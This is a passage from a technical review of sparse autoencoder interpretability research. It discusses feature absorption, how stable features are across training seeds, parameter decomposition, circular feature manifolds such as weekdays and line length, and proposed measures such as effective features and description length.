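| Absorption (δ) | General latent on "short" | Specific latent on "short" | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Full absorption gives the lowest penalty. The proof leaves out the lengths of the directions, which Templeton and colleagues include in their penalty. With the lengths included, the penalty falls from 2 to about 1.41 rather than to 1, so absorption still lowers the loss.

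Chanin and colleagues also produced the effect in a toy setting with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly. When a specific feature could occur only with a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one but still represented the two independent features correctly. The effect was weaker when the link between the features was weaker. If the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent was still active when both features were present, but at strength 0.67 instead of 1.

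Absorption is harder to notice than ordinary splitting. In another dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words that start with a lower-case "l" and one for words that start with a capital "L". Anyone who finds both can add them together and recover "starts with L". With absorption, the words a latent misses look arbitrary. A researcher who counted only latent 6510 would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the first letter of "short". To list every latent that carries "starts with S", she would have to include latents for particular words, and the list might become very long. An explanation that uses a single feature in the model could then need many latents in the dictionary.

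The effect seems widespread. Chanin and colleagues found it in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on two other small models. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with a lower L0. Their measure probably misses many cases, because it counts absorption only when the main latents don't activate at all and a single other latent clearly takes their place.

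### Remedies

Adjusting the SAE's settings helps only partly. Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs with a low L0 tended to learn first-letter latents that were rarely wrong but missed many words, while those with a high L0 tended to miss fewer words but give more false alarms. The best L0 was around 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, and varied by letter. No SAE did as well as the probe. But researchers can only train a probe for a feature they already know to look for, so probes can't replace SAEs for counting unknown features.

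Till suggests adding a penalty for overlapping directions. This would discourage composition and absorption, since a latent for "blue square" overlaps with one for "blue", and t + s overlaps with s. In a quick test described in the comments on his post, the penalty reduced a reconstruction score from 0.846 to 0.828 and left L0 almost unchanged. The small drop is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the new latents are closer to the model's features. If Bricken and colleagues are right that true features lie in tight clusters, the penalty would push the SAE away from those features.

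Matryoshka SAEs train dictionaries of several sizes at once. Each smaller dictionary forms the first part of the next, and each has to reconstruct the activation vector by itself. This discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the latent for "starts with S" but not the one for "short". Without absorption, it reconstructs "short" as s and misses only t, for a squared error of 1. With full absorption, its reconstruction is zero and the squared error is 2. For any δ in between, absorption adds δ² to the error and lowers the penalty by λδ. The best δ is therefore λ/2 instead of 1, which is 0.05 if λ is 0.1.

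Nesting does not prevent absorption if the latents for "starts with S" and "short" both belong to the smallest dictionary, because that dictionary can still reconstruct the word perfectly when absorption occurs. The researcher also has to choose how many dictionaries to nest and how large to make each one. Comparing two explanations by their number of features would give a different total at each level, and the researcher would still need a reason to use one level instead of another.

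## Whether repeated analyses find the same features

Researchers who agree on a dictionary size may still get different lists of features. An SAE starts training from random weights, and a number called the seed determines those weights. If a layer contains a definite set of features and SAEs find them, different seeds should produce the same list.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small research language model. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the model's sixth feedforward layer. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both SAEs and changed only the random seed.

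Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the latents met this standard, even though it is lenient: two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart.

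Each SAE has 32,768 latents, but 42% are shared, so the two together have about 51,800 distinct latents. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs with new seeds. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents matched nothing in the other eight, so the nine SAEs together have more than 100,000 distinct latents. The unmatched share was still falling slowly as they added seeds, but the best-fitting curve levels off above zero. If the share levels off, every further run will add latents that match none from earlier runs.

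For Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared only 30% of them. Larger dictionaries and more active latents lowered the overlap between seeds, while longer training raised it. Leask and colleagues had found counterparts for 94% of latents, but they used smaller dictionaries and a ReLU SAE instead of a TopK one. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with ReLU SAEs.

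At least one of the unshared latents was meaningful. It responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description scored 0.865 out of 1 at separating texts that activated the latent from texts that didn't. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Someone who ran only that other SAE might not have learned that the layer carries information about country names in court citations.

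### The same information in different directions

Two differing lists can still share the most important features, or carry the same information in different directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested both possibilities with 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. They compared only decoder directions, again with a threshold of 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

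Removing stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones. This was true even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, to make up for unstable latents being active less than half as often. Automatic descriptions mentioned a substring, or part of a word, for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones. They mentioned phrases for 32% of stable latents and 4% of unstable ones. A latent for plural subjects would therefore be more likely to recur than one for a rare word fragment.

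Recurrence also distinguishes trained networks from untrained ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared. Automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well, so a high-scoring description is weaker evidence of a real feature than recurrence.

The evidence that unstable latents carry the same information is more mixed. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable directions of one SAE span roughly the same region of activation space as those of another. They reproduced this with synthetic data in 32 dimensions, using 80 features that pointed in all directions and 20 that lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They don't claim that every unstable latent arises as it did in the synthetic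 data. But in GPT-2, the unstable latents span about 60% of the dimensions, and any two regions that large must share at least 20% of the dimensions.

Two dictionaries can give different counts even if they carry exactly the same information. In the two-neuron layer, the directions are (1, 0) for plural, (−0.5, 0.87) for past tense and (−0.5, −0.87) for question. A second SAE might learn the opposite directions: (−1, 0), (0.5, −0.87) and (0.5, 0.87). Either set can produce any activation vector using at most two active latents. But no direction in one set has a similarity above 0.5 with any direction in the other, so none of the latents count as shared.

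| Activation vector | Active latents in the first SAE | Active latents in the second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.87) | 2 | 1 |

The first SAE needs fewer latents for the first vector, and the second needs fewer for the second vector. Agreement about the plane they span doesn't help an analyst decide which vector involves fewer features.

### Making the list repeatable

Researchers can get a more repeatable list by choosing a different type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2. One was JumpReLU, in which each latent has its own learned threshold for becoming active.

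| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, the SAEs with more stable latents reconstruct the activations less accurately. Researchers disagree about which types of SAE are more stable, though, and at least one other team found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU ones.

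Repeatability alone is easy to achieve. *Decomposing Activations into Features* (Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek, 2023) describes singular value decomposition, a standard method that finds the directions along which the activation vectors are largest on average. It normally gives the same directions every time, and finding one more doesn't change the earlier ones. But the directions are all at right angles to each other, so if the layer stores features in superposition, the method will give the same incomplete list every time.

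Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to make SAEs repeatable without losing accuracy. They required each direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of real activation vectors. To make this practical, they grouped the activation vectors into 32,000 clusters and built the directions from the cluster centres, allowing a small correction. They tested the method on DINOv2, an image model from Meta. Stability, measured as the average similarity between dictionaries after the best pairing, was 0.927 for the archetypal SAE compared with 0.542 for an ordinary TopK SAE, with almost the same reconstruction accuracy.

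Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found another explanation for the high score. Every archetypal SAE had started from the same cluster centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training. Brzozowski and Chung gave ordinary TopK SAEs the same starting point and measured the average distance between the dictionaries of two runs, where distance is 1 minus similarity.

| SAE | Distance, image model | Distance, language model |
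|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

When runs started from the same point, the ordinary SAEs agreed more closely than the archetypal ones. Brzozowski and Chung also trained both types from random starts on Pythia 160M. After 50 million tokens, the distance was about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for ordinary ones, so the constraint seems to have slowed their convergence. The tests were small, using pictures of rabbits for the image model and one layer of the language model. But they show that agreement between runs is evidence of real features only if the runs start from different points.

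Archetypal SAEs may still find better features. Fel and colleagues made collages from known sets of objects and checked how well a single latent could detect each object. The archetypal SAEs were about 94% to 96% accurate, compared with 81% to 83% for TopK SAEs. Because this test compares the latents with a known answer, it is better evidence of whether they are correct than agreement between runs is.

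Other methods improve agreement without giving runs the same starting point. Brzozowski and Chung's *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each latent's encoder weights to its decoder direction, which removes some of the freedom that lets runs differ. On Gemma 2 2B, this made dictionaries from different seeds more alike throughout training. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled latents from many SAEs and built a new SAE from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, but they had set its size at 16,384 latents in advance. A method like this can make the features more repeatable while the researcher still decides how many to include.

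### Dividing the computation or the weights

Besides dividing a network's activations with SAEs, researchers can divide its computation with transcoders. A transcoder is like an SAE, but it learns to predict a layer's output from that layer's input. Each latent reads one direction in the input and writes another in the output, so it represents a step in a computation more than a stored feature. In a cross-layer transcoder, one latent can write to several layers.

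Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced an early version for toy models, and Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a later version to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix, the table of weights that turns one list of numbers into the next, as a sum of simple matrices that each respond to one direction in the input and produce output along one direction. The aim of training is that the model needs only a few of these matrices on any input, and that any combination of the others can be removed without changing its output.

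The words "in any combination" affect the count. Suppose one piece raises the score for "are" by 2 and another lowers it by 2. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that removes them together would count neither as used. Bushnaq and colleagues count both, because removing only one changes the output.

Different sets of pieces can add up to the same original weights. For example, a matrix that copies two numbers unchanged is the sum of one piece that copies the first number and one that copies the second. It is also the sum of one piece that copies the input's component along (0.6, 0.8) and one that copies its component along (−0.8, 0.6). *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes parameter decompositions as "otherwise nonunique" and narrows the choice by tying each piece to the activation features it reads or writes.

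Bushnaq and colleagues allowed their method up to 38,912 pieces, but only 9,972 remained in use, about 205 of them on each token. They also report less feature splitting than with transcoders. Both results suggest that the count depends less on the size the researcher chose. But it still depends on the cutoff for counting a piece as in use, and the 205 pieces don't fully reproduce the model. When they ran the model with only the pieces their method marked as needed, its prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the model had passed after about 12% of its original training. When they searched harder for damaging combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces, the model's predictions changed drastically.

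The totals from these methods can't be compared directly because their units differ in size. The table shows how many weights define one unit in the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, leaving out constants such as biases. In that model, layers pass on vectors of 768 numbers and each feedforward layer has 3,072 neurons.

| Unit | What it does | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latent | reads and rebuilds part of one activation vector | 1,536 |
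| Transcoder latent | reads a layer's input and writes to its output | 1,536 |
| Cross-layer transcoder latent that writes to four layers | reads one layer's input and writes to all four outputs | 3,840 |
| Piece of a feedforward weight matrix | does part of the work of one matrix | 3,840 |

A feedforward layer has two weight matrices, so a step that one transcoder latent can represent may require two weight components. Bushnaq and colleagues use Occam's razor to compare methods, but only on the assumption that the objects being counted contain similar amounts of computational machinery. They therefore counted active units per module, per feedforward layer and by the number of active parameters. On all three counts, their method gave a better trade-off than transcoders between the number of active units and prediction accuracy. But they had trained their method to reproduce the model's final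 output, while the transcoders had been trained to reproduce each layer's output. When they trained both for the same goals, their method no longer had a clear advantage.

Comparisons are more useful when they are limited to one behaviour. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) looks only for the parts of a network's weights that process a chosen set of inputs, such as sentences that test verb agreement. A researcher could count the parts used for that task without decomposing the whole model, though these parts would still be a different kind of unit from SAE latents.

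### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Repeated analyses might disagree because the methods search badly, or because many explanations pass the tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, separated these possibilities by studying networks so small that they could search the possible explanations almost exhaustively. One of the networks had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR from simpler steps in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or check separately for each of the two cases where only one input is 1.

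Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning every neuron in it a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with the neuron's activations. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and using a test based on causal abstraction to look for places in the network that matched the algorithms' steps. Both algorithms passed. There were 159 ways to map them onto the network, all with perfect scores, so a better search would not have settled which explanation was correct.

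The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

These totals overstate how many different algorithms were possible, because Méloux and colleagues count one algorithm found in two sets of neurons as two incompatible explanations. Large language models may also be more constrained, since they have to do many things with the same weights. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four tasks. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had many explanations, with 3,209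 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Stricter tests might eliminate many of these explanations. The circuit test removes everything outside the circuit at once, so it can miss two parts that cancel each other out. Bushnaq and colleagues require that unneeded parts be removable in any combination, which would catch such cases. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest that an explanation should justify whatever it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the explanation with the fewest parts would be enough, and in their experiments it didn't narrow the choice to one.

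Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether a network must have a single correct decomposition. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to explain, and none of these levels is the only real one. Williams and colleagues think researchers should likewise judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand, predict and control the network. This view explains why transcoders and parameter decomposition can both be useful. It helps less with two SAEs that differ only in their seed, because they describe the same layer at the same level for the same purpose.

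## Features that are circles or surfaces

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) suggests another reason why two SAEs that differ only in their seed can learn different features. Both may be dividing a continuous shape into pieces, and there are many equally good ways to divide it.

When we count directions, we assume that a feature varies only in strength. The day of the week doesn't fit this assumption well. Sunday comes just before Monday, so no arrangement along a single line puts every day next to both of its neighbours. A circle does, but it takes up two dimensions. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the days follow at equal angles, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). The first coordinate is the same for Tuesday and Sunday, so it can't identify the day by itself.

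### When a feature can't be split

Any two directions span a plane, so researchers need a way to tell a plane that holds one feature from a plane that holds two. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature with k dimensions as a function f that gives k numbers for every input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if rotating the axes and shifting the origin can split it into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

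- The parts are independent: p(a, b) = p(a) p(b).
- The feature is a mixture: p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b).

Here p is the probability distribution over inputs on which the feature is active. In a mixture, b is zero on a share w of those inputs, as δ(b) indicates, and the rest occupy a separate region. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts of a place's location. A dog's breed might be a mixture, with a separate direction for each breed. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift satisfies either condition.

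A complete circle is irreducible. Its two coordinates aren't independent, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. The circle isn't a mixture either, because a straight line crosses it in at most two points. Seven exact points on a circle are harder to classify, because a line through two of them contains two sevenths of the inputs, which would make them a mixture by the strict definition.

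Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

M(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²])

S is the smallest amount of information, in bits, that one part of a feature gives about the other under any rotation. M is the largest share of active inputs that fits in a narrow band around a line, where v and c set the line and ε, here 0.1, sets the band's width. A high S and a low M suggest that the feature is irreducible. For weekdays in GPT-2, S was 0.95 bits and M was 0.475, so nearly half the active inputs fitted in one band. The weekday feature was closer to irreducible than typical candidates, but Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure a degree of irreducibility, which is possibly subjective. Counting irreducible features also requires choosing a cutoff.

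### Circles that models use

Engels and colleagues searched for such features by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in calendar order. These three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 groups on the two scores combined. In Mistral 7B, a larger open model, they found circles for days and months.

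They then tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The table shows how many answers were correct.

| Model | Days | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the tasks, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model uses it for calendar arithmetic.

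For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues trained a probe to find the plane in which the starting day lies on a circle. They moved the model's point to the position of another day and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations did. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended on the point's angle.

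The circle they had found with the SAE, without using these prompts, also worked. In Mistral's eighth layer, it changed the gap between the scores for the old and new answers nearly as much as the probe's circle did. Two layers earlier, the SAE circle still worked, while the eighth-layer probe had almost no effect.

In Mistral, the activations for phrases such as "very late on Monday" fell between the points for Monday and Tuesday. This makes the circle look more like a continuous representation of time than seven separate points.

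### One, two or seven

The weekday circle gives three counts, each of which suits a different definition of a representation.

| What one counts | Number | Definition that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible features | 1 | A state that the network uses as a whole and that can't be split |
| Dimensions of the circle | 2 | A direction in activation space |
| Latents, if each day has its own | 7 or more | A vehicle for one content, such as "Monday" |

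The interventions support counting the days of the week as one representation, since they treat the day as a single variable with seven values, but they don't rule out counting seven. Projecting the days onto Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and less for the others. A neuron with a bias of −0.62 and a ReLU would respond only to Monday, and the next layer could have one such neuron for each day. Seven points on a circle also look like the pentagon in which the toy network of Elhage and colleagues stored five unrelated features. The main difference is that the days follow calendar order, which unrelated features would not be expected to do.

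If every direction is a representation, it is natural to count two for the circle of days, but neither direction stands for a day. The number of dimensions is also debatable. The circle's radius varies with how strongly the day is present, so Engels and colleagues suggest thinking of the whole shape as a cone, which has three dimensions. But the angle alone identifies the day, so the count could also be one.

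### How a dictionary tiles a circle

An SAE can use many more than seven latents for a circle, because extra latents lower its loss even when it already reconstructs every point. Suppose the points fill a circle of radius 1 and the SAE has n latents at equal angles. Reconstructing a point midway between two neighbouring latents requires both, with a total strength of 1/cos(180°/n), which falls toward 1 as n grows.

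| Latents on the circle | Total strength at a midpoint |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 1.08 |
| 24 | 1.01 |

The sparsity penalty keeps falling, although the circle stays the same. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on a circle like this and found that the loss could take dozens of latents to level off. Researchers call this tiling, and they call a feature that forms a curve or surface a feature manifold.

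Michaud and colleagues also asked how tiling affects a whole dictionary. If feature i occurs on a share pᵢ of inputs and gets nᵢ latents, the average loss is

Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ),

where Lᵢ is the loss on that feature. A feature that is simply present or absent needs only one latent. If all features are like this, a dictionary of N latents finds the N most common ones. But if Lᵢ keeps falling as nᵢ grows, more latents for a common manifold may lower the loss more than a first latent for a rare feature.

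Suppose pᵢ is proportional to i^−(1+α) and every Lᵢ(n) to n^−β. A higher α means that features become rare more quickly, and a lower β means that tiling reduces the loss more slowly. The number of features found, D, then grows as follows:

- If β is above α, D is proportional to N.
- If β is below α, D is proportional to N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many features. Michaud and colleagues simulated the best allocation of latents when only the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed one latent. With 100 million latents, the simulated SAE found only 3 million features. Nearly all the other latents went to the manifold, so most entries in a list of its latents would be finer divisions of that one feature.

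Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this tiling happens in real SAEs. When they let the distance from the centre vary in their simulation, tiling stopped at about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle. The weekday circle varies in this way, so there is good reason to doubt that it would absorb thousands of latents. Heavy tiling should also produce many latents with almost identical directions, and they saw few of these in Gemma Scope. Their simulation shows that a dictionary can grow without capturing new content, but not how much of the growth in real dictionaries comes from tiling.

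### The length of a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) measured a curve in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a text has lines of limited width, the model predicts where each line will break, which requires tracking how many characters the current line already contains.

In a dictionary of 10 million latents, the researchers found ten that tracked the number of characters in a line. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the latents for longer lines had wider ranges. The researchers then averaged the model's activations for each length from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions accounted for 95% of their variance. Combinations of the ten latents reproduced the curve closely, usually with two or three active at a time. The model's representation of this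 number can therefore count as one quantity, six dimensions, ten latents or 150 values.

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues took a 42-character line and replaced its position in the six dimensions with the position for a different line length. This changed whether the model broke the line. Removing those dimensions hurt predictions much more when the next token was a line break than when it was anything else.

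A linear probe could also predict the length from a single direction, accounting for 98.5% of its variance, but counting only that direction would miss the curve. The model needs the extra dimensions to keep 150 lengths distinct without using very large activations. They also let it detect when the line is nearly full by rotating the curve for the current length against another curve for the maximum width.

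Gurnee and colleagues see the ten latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. They call the extra pieces in the latent description a "complexity tax", which the curve reduces. But researchers can describe a curve only if they already know which quantity to look for, whereas a dictionary can reveal latents for quantities nobody had thought of.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs spread each such shape over many more latents than it has dimensions. Some latents were selective for particular days of the week. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, becoming active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. The latents for one shape didn't reliably point in similar directions, so grouping latents by direction, as Engels and colleagues did, can miss some of them. Bhalla and colleagues had more success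 grouping latents by whether they tend to be active together or exclude each other.

### The case for single directions

Single directions still explain much of what researchers recover. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites the success of linear probes on many models and concepts, experiments that change a model's behaviour by adding one direction, and the many usable directions that SAEs find. It concludes that treating features as directions is a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable multi-dimensional features, and they weren't sure whether their method had missed others or there aren't many.

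Some circles may be made up of separate features, each with its own direction. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress lists of the words that appear in Wikipedia passages. Each of the 10,000 words was a separate feature, and the network had 1,000 dimensions. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle because neighbouring months often appear in the same passages. A linear decoder could still recover the twelve months, accounting for 98% of their variance. The circle in this network was a pattern among twelve features, although it looked like one two-dimensional feature.

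This explains why a circle might follow calendar order, but it doesn't fully explain the weekday results. A linear decoder can't recover twelve separately varying words from two dimensions, so the months in this network must have used more than the plane in which they looked like a circle. But Engels and colleagues kept only the plane of the circle and could still change the models' answers. Prieto and colleagues accept that some circles arise because a network needs the values themselves, such as the sine and cosine of an angle. They suggest checking whether a shape matches how often its parts occur together. If the shape appears even when they don't, the network has probably learned the values.

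Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make a broader case for single directions. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most K features from a fixed set. They prove that if every combination of K features can occur with sufficiently varied strengths, no exact dictionary can use fewer than K features per input. Under the same condition, any exact dictionary with fewer features in total than the original set must use at least 2K on some input. This would give a count a definite target, and the theory predicts that larger dictionaries will keep the common features of smaller ones.

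They tested this prediction on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. Some general latents, such as one for words that start with "a", had split in medium-sized dictionaries but returned in the largest ones. The splitting disappeared when the researchers let more latents be active in the smaller dictionaries, so at least some of it came from the dictionaries' settings.

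Peng and colleagues also report that small sets of single features can reproduce the curved shapes for dates and colours. But the ten latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku also reproduce a curve, so we would expect this result on either view. Peng and colleagues' proof doesn't settle the matter for weekdays either, because it requires every combination of K features to occur. If each day is a separate feature and a token names only one day, the "Monday" and "Tuesday" features are never active together.

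## Measures proposed in place of a plain count

If no single list of features is clearly correct, researchers might still compare explanations using a number that doesn't depend on the list. Splitting a latent is a simple test of such a number. Suppose an SAE has one latent for plural subjects, and a researcher replaces it with two that share its direction, one active on regular plurals and the other on irregular ones. The reconstructions stay the same, so the split reveals nothing new about the network, but a plain count rises by one. A better measure should stay the same, or at least give the researcher a reason to undo the split.

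### Effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, give more weight to latents that activate more. They run an SAE on a sample of inputs, add up how strongly each latent activates, and divide by the total for all latents. If pᵢ is latent i's share, then

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

F = e^H.

H is the entropy of the shares, which is higher when they are more even. Bereska and colleagues call F the number of effective features. Four latents with equal shares give F = 4, while four with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give F = 2.56. Ecologists use the same formula to measure diversity, so a forest with one common kind of tree and several rare ones scores low.

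Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the same features without interference. That seems too strong, because four features that vary independently need four neurons to avoid interference, no matter how rare three of them are. It is safer to treat F as a measure of how evenly an SAE uses its latents.

They tested F on 100 toy networks of the kind Elhage and colleagues introduced, each of which compressed 20 features into 5 neurons. They calculated a reference value from each network's weights, then trained an SAE with 40 latents and calculated the measure again from its activations. The two values had a correlation of 0.94, which shows that they rise and fall together but not that they are equal, since a measure that always gave twice the correct number would have a perfect correlation.

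F can also level off as dictionaries grow. Bereska and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 1,024 latents on a network with 64 hidden neurons. As they added latents, F stopped rising when the sparsity penalty λ was 0.1 or more, but kept rising when λ was 0.01. They attribute the continued rise to needless splitting. But a researcher who chooses λ because it makes F level off has already assumed there is a fixed number to find. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F to compare networks under identical settings, not as an absolute count.

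For Pythia-70M, a small language model, the paper used existing SAEs with 32,768 latents per layer. In one feedforward layer, about 21,000 latents were active at some point in the sample, and F was 5,600. Elsewhere, the paper gives a peak of about 10,000 effective features for the same layer. Both figures are well below the number of active latents and far above the 512 dimensions of the layer's output.

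The best evidence that F can measure something real comes from small networks that reverse short sequences. F was about 12 both for networks that learned the task and for one that the researchers compiled from a program, even though the compiled network had 45 dimensions. Performance fell when the researchers compressed the networks to fewer than about 12 dimensions. However, these networks had little or no superposition, so the results don't show that F is accurate when features overlap.

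F fails the splitting test because splitting a latent with share p into equal halves multiplies F by 2^p. For example, two latents with equal shares give F = 2. If one of them splits into equal halves, the shares become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and F rises to 2^1.5, or about 2.83.

| Share of the latent that splits | F is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.41 |
| 10% | 1.07 |
| 1% | 1.007 |

Splitting a rare latent therefore hardly changes F, but splitting every latent into equal halves doubles it. In the coloured-shapes example, all latents have equal shares, so F equals the plain count, which is 6 for one dictionary and 9 for the other.

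Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that splitting inflates F. They suggest looking for latents that always occur together, since these are probably parts of one feature. This method wouldn't detect the split between regular and irregular plurals, because a single noun is never both.

### Description length

Description length is the number of bits needed to describe a model and then describe the data using that model. According to the minimum description length principle, as *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) presents it, the best model minimizes this total. A good code gives shorter messages to more likely outcomes. An outcome with probability P takes about −log₂ P bits, so specifying one of eight equally likely outcomes takes 3 bits.

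Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the principle to SAEs by imagining that someone wants to send a network's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the decoder once, and then the active latents for each input. If the dictionary has D latents and each activation strength takes B bits, an input takes at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

bits. A larger dictionary can lower L0, but it also makes each active latent more expensive to name.

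They compare three ways of describing GPT-2's activations, with 7 bits for each strength:

| Description | Numbers sent per token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| All 768 activations | 768 | 5,376 |
| SAE with 25,000 latents | 65 | 1,405 |
| One latent for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, but it multiplies B by log₂ D to get that figure, while its own formula adds them. The SAE needs the fewest bits either way, although one would choose the absurd dictionary in the last row by L0 alone. As Ayonrinde and colleagues point out, the comparison is a little unfair, because the SAE captures only 93% of the variance and the other two descriptions are exact. The figures also leave out the bits needed to send the dictionary.

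Ayonrinde and colleagues then trained SAEs on pictures of handwritten digits and compared dictionaries with the same reconstruction error. Small dictionaries with many active latents learned fragments of digits, while large ones with few active latents learned nearly whole digits. The dictionary that gave the shortest description had latents that looked like pen strokes, which can be reused in several digits. This is encouraging, but people already think of digits as made of strokes, whereas nobody knows in advance what the right parts of a language model's activations look like.

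### When splitting saves bits

Description length passes the splitting test for plural subjects. The second latent needs its own direction, which takes 768 × 16 = 12,288 bits if the direction has 768 numbers at 16 bits each. If regular and irregular plurals were equally common, each plural subject would also take one more bit to specify which of the two latents is active. The split doesn't shorten any other part of the description, so the shortest description doesn't include it.

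By contrast, a split that lowers the reconstruction error can save bits every time the latent is active, while its extra direction adds only a fixed number of bits. With enough data, even a small saving per activation adds up to more than that fixed number, so the number of latents in the shortest description can grow with the sample size.

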